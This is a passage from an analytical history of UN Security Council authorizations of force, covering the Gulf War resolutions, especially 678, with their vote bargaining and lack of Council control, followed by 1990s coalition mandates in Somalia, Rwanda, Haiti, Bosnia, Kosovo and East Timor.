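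The Council authorized only Britain to act, only at Beira, and only against ships reasonably believed to be carrying Rhodesian oil. It did not require reports or set an end date, but Britain reported two days after the vote in its *Letter dated 11 April 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966). The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until Mozambique became independent in 1975, but by then Rhodesia had been importing oil by other routes for years, chiefly through South Africa. The mandate kept Britain within limits that everyone could check, but it was too narrow to stop Rhodesia's oil imports.

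### From condemnation to a naval blockade

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon annexed it. This time the Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, sided with the United States. Gorbachev announced on the day of the invasion that he would halt arms deliveries, and the Council adopted Resolution 660 within hours by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. The Council found a breach of the peace, demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to its positions of 1 August, and called on the two countries to negotiate.

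Four days later the Council adopted Resolution 661, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The resolution imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq and occupied Kuwait, and affirmed the right of individual and collective self-defence in response to the Iraqi attack. According to the lawyer Oscar Schachter, the Council had never before recognized in a resolution that collective self-defence applied to a particular situation. On 9 August the Council unanimously declared the annexation void in Resolution 662, and on 18 August it demanded in Resolution 664 that Iraq let foreigners leave.

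Enforcing the embargo at sea raised the same problem that Britain had faced off Beira. Iraqi tankers were carrying oil down the Gulf, and American warships were close enough to stop them. In ADST's oral history *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, recalls that "our military guys" wanted to seize the tankers "regardless of whether we had a Security Council resolution or not". Washington and London argued that Kuwait's request for help already gave them the right to stop the tankers under Article 51. James Baker, the Secretary of State, persuaded President George Bush to wait so that Moscow could support a resolution.

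The Council adopted Resolution 665 on 25 August by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It called on states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" that had naval forces in the region to halt ships and inspect their cargoes. They could use measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances" and "under the authority of the Security Council". The word "force" does not appear in that paragraph of the resolution, but Pickering remembers that it "was clearly implied".

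Resolution 665 also shows how far Washington would go to accommodate Soviet interest in the Military Staff Committee of the 1945 plan. *Bush To Gorbachev*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, urged Bush to make Moscow choose sides and complained that Soviet diplomats had lobbied behind the scenes over the placing of American, Soviet and other forces before supporting the resolution. In the adopted text, the Council asked the participating states to coordinate their naval operations using the Committee's mechanisms "as appropriate", to consult the Secretary-General, and to report to the Council and its sanctions committee.

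In September the Soviet Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went further and told the General Assembly that his government was ready to conclude an agreement under Article 43. No other permanent member took up the offer. The five discussed the Gulf in the Military Staff Committee that autumn. In *The military's hand in the United Nations* (1990), the American communist Sam Marcy attacked these meetings as the most ominous development of the crisis. The meetings never produced a plan of operations. Using the Committee would have meant showing American war plans to Soviet and Chinese officers, and either government could have blocked a plan it disliked. The United States already had a headquarters in Saudi Arabia and did not need the Committee to run a war.

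### Troops first, resolution second

On 8 August Bush announced that he was sending American troops to defend Saudi Arabia. On 8 November he announced reinforcements that would roughly double the force and give it an offensive option. American diplomats began their main drive for a resolution authorizing force only after that, although officials had studied the idea since September.

Bush's decision to send reinforcements roughly limited how long the United States could wait for sanctions to work, even before the Council debated a deadline. According to a Washington Institute analysis published around the time of the vote, the government had abandoned plans to rotate units and did not have enough troops to keep replacing a force of 400,000. Many soldiers would have to go home by the summer of 1991. If the force shrank while Iraq still held Kuwait, Saddam Hussein could claim that the American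 threat had been empty.

The United States could have attacked without a resolution by relying on collective self-defence, as the British Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, preferred. Some lawyers thought that a veto would have barred the coalition from fighting, while others replied that a veto cannot remove a right that states already have. Baker wanted a resolution for political reasons. It would help Arab governments to fight beside Americans, keep Soviet support and put pressure on a doubtful Congress. Another Washington Institute analysis advised Bush that he had to return to the Council but could not "allow that body to tie his hands".

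The text he obtained matched that advice. Baker wanted an explicit reference to force and Shevardnadze wanted softer wording, so they settled on "all necessary means". Washington wanted an earlier deadline than Moscow did, and they compromised on that too. Gorbachev had still not agreed when he met Bush at a European summit in Paris in mid-November, but by the end of the month the Soviet Union was one of four sponsors, with the United States, Britain and Canada. On 29 November Baker chaired the Council, whose presidency the United States held that month.

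### Resolution 678, clause by clause

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)* (1990) is less than a page long. The Council acted "under Chapter VII" without naming an article. This spared it from deciding whether the war would count as enforcement under Article 42 or as self-defence under Article 51. Five numbered paragraphs follow:

1. The Council demands that Iraq comply with Resolution 660 and the later resolutions, and gives it "one final opportunity, as a pause of goodwill".
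2. The Council authorizes certain member states to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq fully complies on or before 15 January 1991.
3. The Council asks all states to provide "appropriate support".
4. The Council asks the states concerned to keep it "regularly informed" on the progress of their actions.
5. The Council remains "seized of the matter", which means that it keeps the question on its agenda.

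The authorization in paragraph 2 applies to "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait", a group that the Council neither listed nor limited. Any government could join by arrangement with the exiled Kuwaiti rulers in Saudi Arabia, which in practice meant with Washington and Riyadh. By contrast, the Council had named Britain alone for Beira, and in Korea it had at least named the state that would command.

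Once the 15 January deadline had passed, the coalition could attack without a second vote. The Council left the coalition's governments to judge whether Iraq had "fully" complied, so they would have decided whether a partial withdrawal was enough. A state that disagreed would have needed nine Council votes, and no veto, to stop the war.

"All necessary means" permits whatever force the authorized purposes require, so the limits depend on those purposes. Resolution 678 allowed the coalition to "uphold and implement" Resolution 660 and the later resolutions, whose central demand was Iraq's withdrawal, and to "restore international peace and security in the area". The Council had used almost the same words as the second purpose for Korea in Resolution 83, and the General Assembly had gone on to approve an attempt to unify the country. In the Gulf, the Council did not define the area or the peace,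 so the phrase could cover anything from driving the last Iraqi soldier out of Kuwait to destroying Iraq's army, its weapons factories or its government. American and British lawyers cited it for years afterwards.

When the Council authorized war in November, it gave states a lighter duty to report than it had for the blockade in August. Its blockade resolution had mentioned the Military Staff Committee and consultation with the Secretary-General, but Resolution 678 mentioned neither. States had only to report "progress", which they could do after the event.

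The Council appointed no commander and did not ask any state to appoint one. It did not restrict targets or weapons, although the ordinary laws of war still applied. It set no end date and no test for when the task was complete. Three permanent members (the United States, Britain and France) were preparing to fight, and each could veto a resolution ending the authorization. The morning after the vote, *Bush Wins the Right to Look for Trouble* (1990), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the resolution's omissions allowed the Pentagon to direct the use of force.

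Several members pointed out these gaps before the vote, but their remarks did not change the text. Yemen's ambassador, Abdalla al-Ashtal, told the Council that it was creating "authority without accountability", because the commanders would answer to governments and not to the UN. Malaysia and Colombia both voted in favour. Malaysia warned that the resolution did not authorize excessive force, and Colombia's foreign minister asked the Council to create a framework for negotiations at the same time.

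### What governments received for their votes

Twelve members voted for Resolution 678, Cuba and Yemen voted against and China abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and no veto. Four permanent members supported it, and Canada, Finland and Romania were fairly safe votes, so the United States had to win two more from Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Malaysia and Zaire. All five voted in favour. None of their votes was decisive on its own, but the United States wanted a large majority and bargained for it.

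*Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making* (Weston 1991), a critique by the American international lawyer Burns Weston that draws on press reports, has the most detailed contemporary list of these bargains in its notes. China had faced Western sanctions since its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The day before the vote, the press reported that its foreign minister had been invited to Washington. On 4 December the World Bank approved a $114 million loan to China. Saudi Arabia promised the Soviet Union, which was short of money and food, about $1 billion in aid to get through the winter.

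The bargaining also involved the Council's discussion of Israel. Cuba, Malaysia, Yemen and Colombia had a draft resolution pending on the protection of Palestinians, and they threatened to press for a vote on it before the Council turned to force against Iraq. According to the Washington Institute's *Negotiating in "Good Faith"* (1990), they agreed to wait after the United States promised to negotiate on the draft. On 20 December the United States voted for a modified version, Resolution 681, which criticized Israel. The Institute called this the first "payoff" for Resolution 678. Of the four, only Malaysia and Colombia had voted for force.

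Governments outside the Council that sent troops also gained. The United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. Bush met Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, in November, although the State Department listed Syria as a sponsor of terrorism. The European Community later reportedly released $200 million in frozen Syrian assets.

Yemen became the standard example of what a vote against the United States could cost. It was the only Arab member of the Council and had close ties to Iraq. Soon after al-Ashtal voted, an American diplomat told him that it was "the most expensive no vote you ever cast". The United States then cancelled an aid programme of about $70 million. Cuba also voted against the resolution, but it had been under an American embargo since the 1960s and received no American aid that could be cut.

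Saudi Arabia withdrew Yemeni workers' special residence rights in September, and several hundred thousand had left before Yemen voted against Resolution 678 on 29 November. The expulsion was therefore not revenge for the vote, although accounts of the case often describe it that way. The Saudi government was punishing Yemen for its position in the whole crisis, and this cost Yemen far more than the loss of American aid. In December the Council's sanctions committee included Yemen among 18 states that it recommended for help with the cost of the embargo, although such recommendations did not oblige anyone to pay.

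Weston suggests that the bargaining with China may have made Resolution 678 invalid. The UN does not count a voluntary abstention as a veto, but in his view one obtained through pressure might count. This is hard to accept, because governments trade favours for votes on most important questions and no one could say how much pressure makes an abstention involuntary. China also had its own reasons to abstain, since it opposed the annexation but disliked authorizing force. Weston's political point is more persuasive. Few elected members could have withstood the treatment Yemen received, and they knew this when they voted. The press reports cannot show how many would have voted differently without inducements, but researchers have since studied the question with data on aid and votes.

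### Who fought and who commanded

More than thirty countries joined the coalition. Published counts of their forces differ, partly because some include everyone who served at any point and others include only those present when the fighting began. The largest contingents were roughly as follows.

| Country | Approximate strength in early 1991 |
|---|---|
| United States | 540,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 60,000 to 100,000 |
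| United Kingdom | 45,000 to 53,000 |
| Egypt | 35,000 |
| France | 15,000 to 18,000 |
| Syria | 15,000 |
| Kuwait | 7,000 to 10,000 |

Most of the other coalition members, including Pakistan, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Bangladesh, sent a few thousand people or fewer. The United States therefore supplied about two-thirds or more of the personnel, and a larger share of the aircraft and warships.

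Two commands operated side by side. General Norman Schwarzkopf, head of the United States Central Command, directed the American and British forces and, during the ground offensive, the French division. Lieutenant General Khalid bin Sultan, a Saudi prince, commanded the Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian, Kuwaiti and other mainly Muslim contingents. A coordination centre in Riyadh linked the two headquarters. Arab governments therefore did not have to place their soldiers under an American general in a war against another Arab state. Saudi Arabia also had a say over when the war began, because Baker and King Fahd had agreed in November that an attack from Saudi territory needed the approval of both heads of state.

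Schwarzkopf's staff planned the campaign, and American officers drew up the daily list of air targets. Other governments mainly set limits on what their own troops would do. Egyptian and Syrian units fought only in Kuwait, and Syria kept its soldiers largely in reserve. France at first limited its aircraft to targets in Kuwait, then let them strike Iraq as well. The French defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, resigned on 29 January because he thought the war was moving away from the UN's aims, but the bombing continued.

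Allies had less influence than their financial contributions might suggest. The war cost the United States about $61 billion. Other governments pledged about $54 billion of this, most of it from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany. The Gulf states had a direct interest in the result and some influence through their territory. Japan and Germany paid about $16 billion between them but had no part in the command.

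The American Congress faced a more definite decision than any ally except Saudi Arabia. On 12 January 1991 it authorized Bush to use force "pursuant to" Resolution 678, by 250 votes to 183 in the House of Representatives and 52 to 47 in the Senate. The measure would have failed if three senators had switched their votes. The resolution gave the Council no control over the American military, but it probably helped to persuade Congress, which did have such control, to authorize force.

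### The Council during the fighting

UN Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar flew to Baghdad for a last attempt at mediation before the deadline. Bush had telephoned him on 10 January to wish him well. The White House account of the call, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the President's Conversation* (Fitzwater, 1991), credited the UN with a key role in building and maintaining the coalition. The talks with Saddam Hussein failed, and the coalition began bombing Iraq and Kuwait in the early hours of 17 January, local time.

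The coalition's governments sent the Council letters describing operations that had already taken place, and in that sense they met their duty to report. They did not use the letters to ask for approval of targets or of the next phase, and Resolution 678 did not require them to.

In late January, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, wanted the Council to discuss a peace initiative. The Council's president, from Zaire, reportedly promised time for it in informal consultations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union insisted that the Council take no action until Iraq showed signs of relenting, according to *The Gulf War*, a daily digest in the Los Angeles Times.

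Cuba and Yemen kept asking for a formal meeting. The Council held one on 13 February, but a majority voted to close it to the public. Earlier that day, American aircraft had bombed a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, killing more than 400 civilians. American officers said they had identified the building as a military command post. The closed meeting resumed several times over the following weeks. On 16 February members had three Cuban draft resolutions before them (UN Security Council 1991), and none passed. The meeting's transcript ran to more than 350 pages, but between 29 November and 2 March the Council adopted no resolution on the conflict.

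Weston quotes a newsletter on UN affairs that blamed American resistance for the lack of open sessions at the most critical period. He also quotes The Economist, which wrote that the Americans kept the UN "at arm's length" during the fighting. American diplomats had a reason beyond secrecy, since a public debate might have let Saddam Hussein believe that the coalition was splitting. Without open sessions, governments with no troops in the Gulf lost their one public opportunity to question those that did.

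Pérez de Cuéllar had no more influence over operations than these governments did. When Iraq began firing missiles at Israel, he urged the Israelis to be patient and said the UN could not do much for the moment. The United States worked much harder to keep Israel out of the war, since Arab governments might have left the coalition if Israel had joined. The Los Angeles Times reported that Pérez de Cuéllar also condemned allied air raids on the Baghdad–Amman highway, which refugees were using to reach Jordan. The State Department replied that truck drivers used the road to break the embargo and that Iraq mixed military equipment with civilian convoys.

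Iraq held the Secretary-General personally responsible for the bombing of civilians. He rejected the charge, and fairly, because he had no power to stop the raids. The accusation still affected the UN's reputation. Many people in the Middle East knew that the Council had authorized the war and saw it as the UN's.

In an interview printed in Le Monde on 9 February, Pérez de Cuéllar said that the UN had little to do with the fighting. In a remark that lawyers still repeat, he accepted that the war was lawful because the Council had authorized it, but denied that it was a United Nations war, and observed that Schwarzkopf did not wear a blue helmet. Boutros-Ghali later took a similar position on the command in Korea. Both men separated the Council's permission from the UN's responsibility. This suited the UN, which could not control the commanders, but it left victims with nowhere at the UN to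 take their complaints.

### The Soviet peace plan

The Soviet Union supported the authorization but tried to prevent the ground war it permitted. After Gorbachev made a new appeal for peace on 9 February, his envoy Yevgeny Primakov travelled to Baghdad through Tehran with what he called "some ideas on a way out", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Moscow had influence in Baghdad as Iraq's arms supplier, and Iran had given refuge to more than 100 Iraqi warplanes. Moscow and Tehran both accepted the twelve resolutions as a framework but decided to work outside the UN, because Iraq believed that the United States could push almost anything through the Council.

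On 22 February the Soviet government announced terms that Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, had accepted in Moscow. Iraq would start to withdraw the day after a ceasefire, leave Kuwait City within four days and the rest of Kuwait within 21 days, and the Council's resolutions would then lapse. Bush answered the same day with an ultimatum that Iraq begin a large-scale withdrawal by noon on 23 February, Washington time, leave Kuwait City within 48 hours and finish within a week.

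The Soviet terms would have given Iraq three weeks to withdraw, enough time to remove its tanks and artillery in good order. They would also have ended the Council's resolutions, cancelling the embargo and Iraq's liability for the damage, so they fell short of the full compliance that the Council had demanded. But they did offer a complete withdrawal from Kuwait, the main demand of Resolution 660. Under the 1945 plan, the permanent members would have had to agree on whether to accept the offer, but Resolution 678 had already left that choice to the coalition.

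Gorbachev telephoned Bush and other leaders to ask for more time. Bush refused, and the ground offensive began before dawn on 24 February. The Soviet Union did not try to withdraw its support for Resolution 678, and an attempt to rescind the resolution would have met three vetoes.

### The ceasefire and its terms

Coalition troops entered Kuwait City within three days. Bush met his advisers at the White House on 27 February, while Iraqi units were fleeing north under air attack. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned Schwarzkopf, who agreed that the fighting could stop. Bush announced that evening that offensive operations would end at midnight, 100 hours after the ground attack began. He informed the principal allies, but the Council took no part in the decision.

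Bush said the suspension would last only if Iraq released prisoners, revealed the location of mines, rescinded the annexation and accepted liability for damage. He asked Baker to request a Council meeting on arrangements for ending the war. On 2 March the Council adopted Resolution 686 by 11 votes to 1, with Cuba against and China, India and Yemen abstaining. The resolution contained most of the conditions Bush had announced three days earlier and stated that paragraph 2 of Resolution 678, which authorized force, remained valid while Iraq carried them out.

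The next day Schwarzkopf and Prince Khalid met Iraqi generals at Safwan, in occupied southern Iraq, to settle the military details of the ceasefire. The Iraqis asked to fly helicopters because the coalition had destroyed their bridges and roads, and Schwarzkopf agreed. The Iraqi army then used armed helicopters to crush uprisings by Shia in the south and Kurds in the north. Bush had publicly encouraged Iraqis to overthrow their ruler. The UN had no representative at the meeting where Schwarzkopf made this mistake.

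The Council had a much larger role in the peace. Resolution 687, of 3 April, passed by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba again against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. In it the Council:

- required Iraq to respect the border with Kuwait that the two countries had agreed in 1963, and guaranteed that border;
- created a demilitarized zone with UN observers;
- ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision, and placed its nuclear materials under the control of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
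- kept most sanctions in force, and set up a fund through which Iraq would pay for the damage that it had caused.

A formal ceasefire would take effect when Iraq accepted the terms of Resolution 687. Iraq did so in a letter dated 6 April that also called the resolution unjust, according to *War in Persian Gulf area ends; Iraq accepts UN cease-fire* (1991). Unlike in Korea, the Council wrote the terms of peace and created bodies to apply them. The United States drafted much of the resolution but needed other members' votes to pass it, and UN staff ran the inspections and the border mission. The Council did not repeal Resolution 678 or state that its authorization of force had ended.

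### "Precarious legitimacy"

In an article subtitled "Precarious Legitimacy", Weston accepted that Iraq had broken the law by invading Kuwait and in much of what it did afterwards. He objected that the Council had avoided responsibility for the force used in response and had left decisions "almost exclusively" to the United States. He criticized the uncertain legal basis of Resolution 678, the pressure used to pass it, the lack of restrictions on the coalition, and how quickly the Council moved from sanctions to war.

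Weston questioned the legal basis of Resolution 678, arguing that Article 42 depended on Article 43 agreements that no state had ever concluded, and that the Council had not clearly invoked self-defence. Schachter replied that nothing in Articles 42 to 45 expressly prevents states from volunteering forces to carry out a Council resolution. Governments have acted on Schachter's view ever since, and a lawyer who prefers Weston's reading of the 1945 Charter still has to account for that practice.

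In 1990 several respected figures argued for giving sanctions more time. The economist Gary Hufbauer, who had studied earlier embargoes, told the Senate that this one would work. Two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Bush to wait, and Brian Urquhart, a former senior UN official, called Iraq "uniquely vulnerable" because it depended on oil. Roger Fisher, who directed Harvard's negotiation project, proposed a resolution that would make withdrawal easier to accept by promising to end sanctions, refrain from attack and send an Arab mediator. Sanctions continued for twelve more years without bringing down Saddam Hussein, but this only partly weakens the argument for waiting, because giving up Kuwait would have been a smaller loss to him than giving up power. Waiting would also have prolonged an occupation in which Iraqi forces were killing and torturing Kuwaitis.

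Weston's complaint about unlimited force is harder to answer. The coalition bombed power stations, bridges and communications across Iraq, as well as the army in Kuwait. A UN mission led by Martti Ahtisaari visited in March and described the effects on Iraq's infrastructure as near-apocalyptic. Estimates of civilians killed directly by the bombing start at about 2,500, and disease and the loss of clean water and electricity killed many more. Schachter defended the resolution's legality but doubted that the laws protecting civilians had "much practical effect" on the air campaign. American commanders did tighten their control over targets in Baghdad after the Amiriyah bombing. The Council did not investigate that attack or any other by the coalition, and the fullest official review of the war was the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress.

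Defenders of the operation point out that Iraq had annexed a UN member, and that within seven months Kuwait had its government and territory back. The coalition also stopped, as MacArthur had not in Korea. Its troops held part of southern Iraq and the road to Baghdad was open, but Bush did not try to overthrow the Iraqi government. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that doing so would have exceeded the UN mandate and broken up the coalition. Bush also feared a long occupation and American casualties, so the mandate was not his only reason for stopping. It does seem to have mattered, because the Arab allies had joined a war to free Kuwait and Congress had tied its own permission to the Council's resolution.

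They also argue that no UN command could have won such a war. The Military Staff Committee had no working headquarters, intelligence service or supply system, and it would have needed Soviet and Chinese agreement to plans that depended on surprise. This is a good argument against the system of 1945, but Weston suggested only a unified command answerable to the UN, with a commander from the country that contributed most. That country would have been the United States, and the record in Korea suggests that Schwarzkopf would have fought much the same campaign under a UN flag. The Council could also have added a time limit, required a new vote before an advance into Iraq, or asked for an inquiry into civilian deaths without putting a UN general in charge. The United States might have refused some of these conditions and relied on Article 51 instead, but there is no sign that the Council's other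 members made it choose.

Bruce Russett and James Sutterlin, whom Weston cites, asked in early 1991 whether a Council that had not controlled the fighting could control the terms of peace. Resolution 687 partly answered this question, since the Council set those terms in detail once the United States wanted it to. They also predicted that members would be less willing to use the same procedure again because it had left them so little control. This prediction was wrong, as the Council authorized another American-led force, for Somalia, in December 1992.

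## The 1990s: authorization becomes routine and lawyers set conditions for it

Between the Gulf War and the end of 1999 the Council authorized coalitions in at least nine more places, from Somalia to East Timor. It was usually responding to a civil war, a famine or a coup rather than an invasion, and it read the phrase "threat to the peace" broadly enough to cover them. Each time it reused the core of Resolution 678, under which states could use all necessary means and keep command of their own troops. Governments that had disliked the open-ended permission of 1990 attached tasks, dates and reporting duties to the new authorizations.

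Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali proposed reviving Article 43 in 1992, but in January 1995 he wrote that it would be "folly" for the UN to try to build its own enforcement capacity at that time.

### The terms of six mandates

By late 1992 civil war threatened about 4.5 million of Somalia's 6 million people with severe malnutrition, and only about 500 of the 3,500 UN troops meant to protect relief had arrived. On 25 November the United States offered to send 20,000 soldiers. The lawyer Chesterman (2000) reports in *Just War or Just Peace?* that the Pentagon wrote the first draft of Resolution 794. India, France and Morocco wanted the UN to keep political command, and they partly succeeded. The final text authorized the Secretary-General to act alongside the volunteering states, set up a commission of Council members to follow the operation, and required a first report within fifteen days.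 The Council passed it unanimously, and China voted for enforcement for the first time. The Council still had no part in choosing commanders or planning operations.

In May 1993 the American-led coalition handed over to a UN force with orders to disarm the Somali factions. That October eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu during a raid on one faction. The soldiers were under American command, but many politicians in Washington blamed the UN, and in May 1994 President Bill Clinton signed a directive setting strict conditions for American participation in UN operations. Governments concluded that coalitions, rather than UN forces, should do any fighting.

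The Council gave the main coalitions of the decade these terms:

| Resolution | Lead | Task | Time limit | Reports | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 794, Somalia (1992) | United States | Make relief work safe | None | Regular, first within 15 days | The Council, by moving to a UN force |
| 929, Rwanda (1994) | France | Protect displaced people and civilians at risk | Two months | Regular, first within 15 days | Nobody had to; the Secretary-General could end it early |
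| 940, Haiti (1994) | United States | Remove the military rulers, return the elected president, make the country secure | None | Regular, first within 7 days of deployment | The Council, on advice from the coalition and the Secretary-General |
| 1031, Bosnia (1995) | NATO | Enforce the military terms of the Dayton peace agreement | One year | Monthly | The Council, by declining to renew |
| 1244, Kosovo (1999) | NATO | Keep the ceasefire, oversee the Yugoslav withdrawal, make it safe for refugees to return | One year, then indefinite | Regular, first within 30 days | The Council, by a new resolution open to veto |
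| 1264, East Timor (1999) | Australia | Restore security, protect the UN mission, help relief | Until a UN force could take over | First within 14 days, then periodic | The Council, by sending a UN force |

Resolution 929 was the first to give a coalition an expiry date. In 1996 and 1997 the Council also set limits of four and a half months for a Canadian-led operation in eastern Zaire, and three months each for an Italian-led force in Albania and an African force in the Central African Republic. Expiry dates gave the Council regular occasions to review what a coalition had done. They also removed the danger of a "reverse veto", in which a permanent member blocks a resolution to end an authorization.

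The reports constrained commanders much less. Coalitions had to report what they had done, but no resolution required them to consult the Council first. In Haiti the Council tried to get independent information by sending a UN team to monitor the American-led force, but Chesterman notes that it did not repeat the experiment. The Council also reserved the decision to end that operation, but it relied on the coalition commander's assessment of whether Haiti was secure. The UN force that took over in March 1995 also had an American commander.

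Authorized states remained free to withdraw. In December 1996 Canada called off by letter its operation in Zaire, because many of the refugees it had meant to help had gone home.

In Kosovo the Council returned to an open-ended mandate. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 to stop its campaign against the province's Albanian majority. The Council had not authorized the bombing, because Russia and China opposed it. After Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which let NATO troops occupy the province for a year and then until the Council decided otherwise. NATO governments had a recent reason to distrust fixed end dates. In February China had vetoed the renewal of a UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, and diplomats widely suspected that it was punishing Macedonia for recognizing Taiwan. A fixed end date in Kosovo would have let Russia or China end NATO's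 mandate by vetoing its renewal.

### Two keys in Bosnia

Before Resolution 1031 put NATO in charge in Bosnia, the UN and NATO had tried to share control over the use of force there. In 1993 the Council declared Sarajevo and five Bosnian towns "safe areas", which UN peacekeepers were to protect from the Bosnian Serb army besieging them. Boutros-Ghali estimated that deterring attacks would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council settled for 7,600 and, in Resolution 836, authorized states to use air power to support the peacekeepers.

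Pakistan and Venezuela abstained. According to *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* (1997), a law journal article, Venezuela described the areas as little more than ethnic reservations under UN protection. It wanted an international force to seize or neutralize the Serbs' heavy weapons.

Resolution 836 did not make clear who would decide to bomb. The Secretary-General was to decide in consultation with Council members, and NATO accepted in August 1993 that its first strike would need his approval. Under the resulting procedure, which officials called the "dual key", each attack needed the consent of both a UN official and a NATO commander, so either could stop it. Boutros-Ghali held the UN key at first, then let his representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, approve strikes to defend peacekeepers under fire. The American admiral who commanded NATO forces in southern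 Europe held the NATO key.

The arrangement produced few strikes, and those were late or small. In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for air support, but approval took so long that the attackers left before any aircraft could act. That November NATO bombed a Serb-held airfield in Croatia from which planes had attacked Bihać. The UN agreed only to strikes on the runway, so the aircraft beside it survived.

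In May 1995 NATO bombed ammunition stores near the Bosnian Serb headquarters. The Serbs responded by taking more than 350 peacekeepers hostage, and UN commanders became still more reluctant to approve strikes. When Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica in July, the Dutch battalion there asked repeatedly for air support. General Bernard Janvier, the UN commander in the former Yugoslavia, decided against it on the evening of 10 July. Two Dutch aircraft attacked the next afternoon, but the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch prisoners, and the strikes stopped at the Dutch government's request. Over the following days Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

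Many people blamed UN command for these failures, and the Council kept enforcement out of the UN's hands afterwards. The blame was only partly fair. Britain and France had thousands of soldiers in the peacekeeping force, while the United States, which pressed hardest for bombing, had no combat troops on the ground. The UN key let governments with exposed troops block attacks that might get those troops killed. The same governments would have had the same argument under a NATO command, and there would still have been too few soldiers around Srebrenica.

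In late July the allies agreed on a firmer response, and Boutros-Ghali gave his military commanders the UN's authority to approve air strikes. On 28 August a shell killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo. The UN and NATO commanders approved a bombing campaign, which began on 30 August after British troops had left Goražde, where the Serbs could have captured them. The Serbs agreed in mid-September to pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo, and peace talks followed at Dayton, Ohio. Chesterman warns that governments that credited air power with this outcome overlooked a Croatian ground offensive that had reversed many Serb gains.

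The dual key was a rare arrangement that let someone outside the lead state refuse a particular attack. It gave the UN real control but weakened accountability, because the UN and NATO could blame each other after each failure. The UN had no such veto under Resolution 1031.

### Two months for France in Rwanda

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda's army, government and militias began killing the Tutsi minority and Hutu opponents. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days. The UN had 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, and on 21 April the Council voted to cut them to about 270. In May it authorized 5,500, but the United States insisted on sending them in stages, and by mid-June there were 503.

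On 20 June France offered to intervene in Rwanda with Senegal until the larger UN force arrived. No other government had a plan ready. France had armed and trained the army of the Hutu-dominated government and had sent troops to support it against the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the mainly Tutsi rebel movement. By June the rebels were winning the war, and they rejected the French offer. They had grounds to suspect that France wanted to rescue its former ally.

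Council members responded by narrowing the mandate over a few days of consultations, adding the two-month limit, the requirement to act impartially and the restriction to humanitarian aims. Resolution 929 then passed on 22 June by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstaining. Voting against it would have meant opposing the only help on offer. Suspicion of French motives explains only some of these abstentions. New Zealand and Brazil objected to having a UN force and a separate coalition with wider powers in the same country, as had happened in Somalia. China pointed to the lack of cooperation from the warring parties, and Nigeria complained about weak oversight by the Council.

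Rwanda held an elected seat on the Council that year, and the government responsible for the genocide still occupied it and voted in favour. Without the votes of Rwanda and of France itself, the resolution would have had eight votes, one short of the nine it needed.

France sent about 2,500 soldiers, alongside several hundred from African countries, and set up a protected zone in the south-west. The force saved many lives, probably more than ten thousand, though most of the genocide's victims were already dead. The zone also sheltered organizers of the killing, many of whom crossed into Zaire. The mandate did not mention arresting them. In 2021 a commission of historians appointed by the French president found that France bore heavy responsibilities for its policy before and during the genocide, but found no evidence that it had been complicit.

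The time limit worked as intended. French troops left in August, although aid organizations, the UN refugee agency and the Clinton administration asked them to stay. An end date can therefore restrain a lead state that other members distrust, but it applies whether or not the people under protection are safe. The Council had made it hard for France to go beyond what it had authorized, but it had no solution to the more basic problem that the states most willing to send soldiers often had interests of their own in the country.

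### Permission for great powers in their own regions

Within six weeks in 1994, the Council supported three operations by permanent members, each in a place where that member had long been influential. On 22 June it authorized France to enter Rwanda. On 21 July it welcomed a Russian-led peacekeeping force in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. On 31 July it authorized the United States to remove the military government of Haiti. Critics charged that each great power was approving the others' operations in return for approval to police its own region.

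There is evidence of bargaining. David Malone, a Canadian diplomat who wrote a history of the Council's role in Haiti, found that Russia threatened to veto a larger mandate there because the United States would not support the wording Russia wanted on Georgia. Russia was also disappointed that it had not received more in return for its vote for the French operation. In the passage Chesterman quotes, Malone says that nobody can establish how far specific promises removed Russia's objections, but Russian, American and French diplomats did not deny that their governments had loosely linked the questions.

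Clinton also needed a settlement in Haiti for domestic reasons. Thousands of Haitians were fleeing by boat to the United States, and he had condemned his predecessor for sending them back but continued the policy after taking office. The Secretary-General reported that the UN could not run the operation itself, which left an American-led coalition as the obvious choice. New Zealand voted in favour but objected that the UN's difficulties should not become "excuses for throwing in the towel". Chesterman argues that in these years the Secretary-General increasingly used his reports to recommend plans he had already agreed with the states concerned, while the real debate moved out of the Council chamber.

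The three operations differed much more in law. The Council did not authorize force in Georgia. Georgia and the Abkhaz leadership had agreed to the Russian-led troops in May, and the Council welcomed them and enlarged a UN observer mission to watch them. Georgia's consent was not entirely free, since it had just lost a war in which Russians had helped the other side. Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had asked for help from exile, and the General Assembly had condemned the coup against him. The United States' request for authorization in Haiti was an improvement on its invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, when it had not asked the Council.

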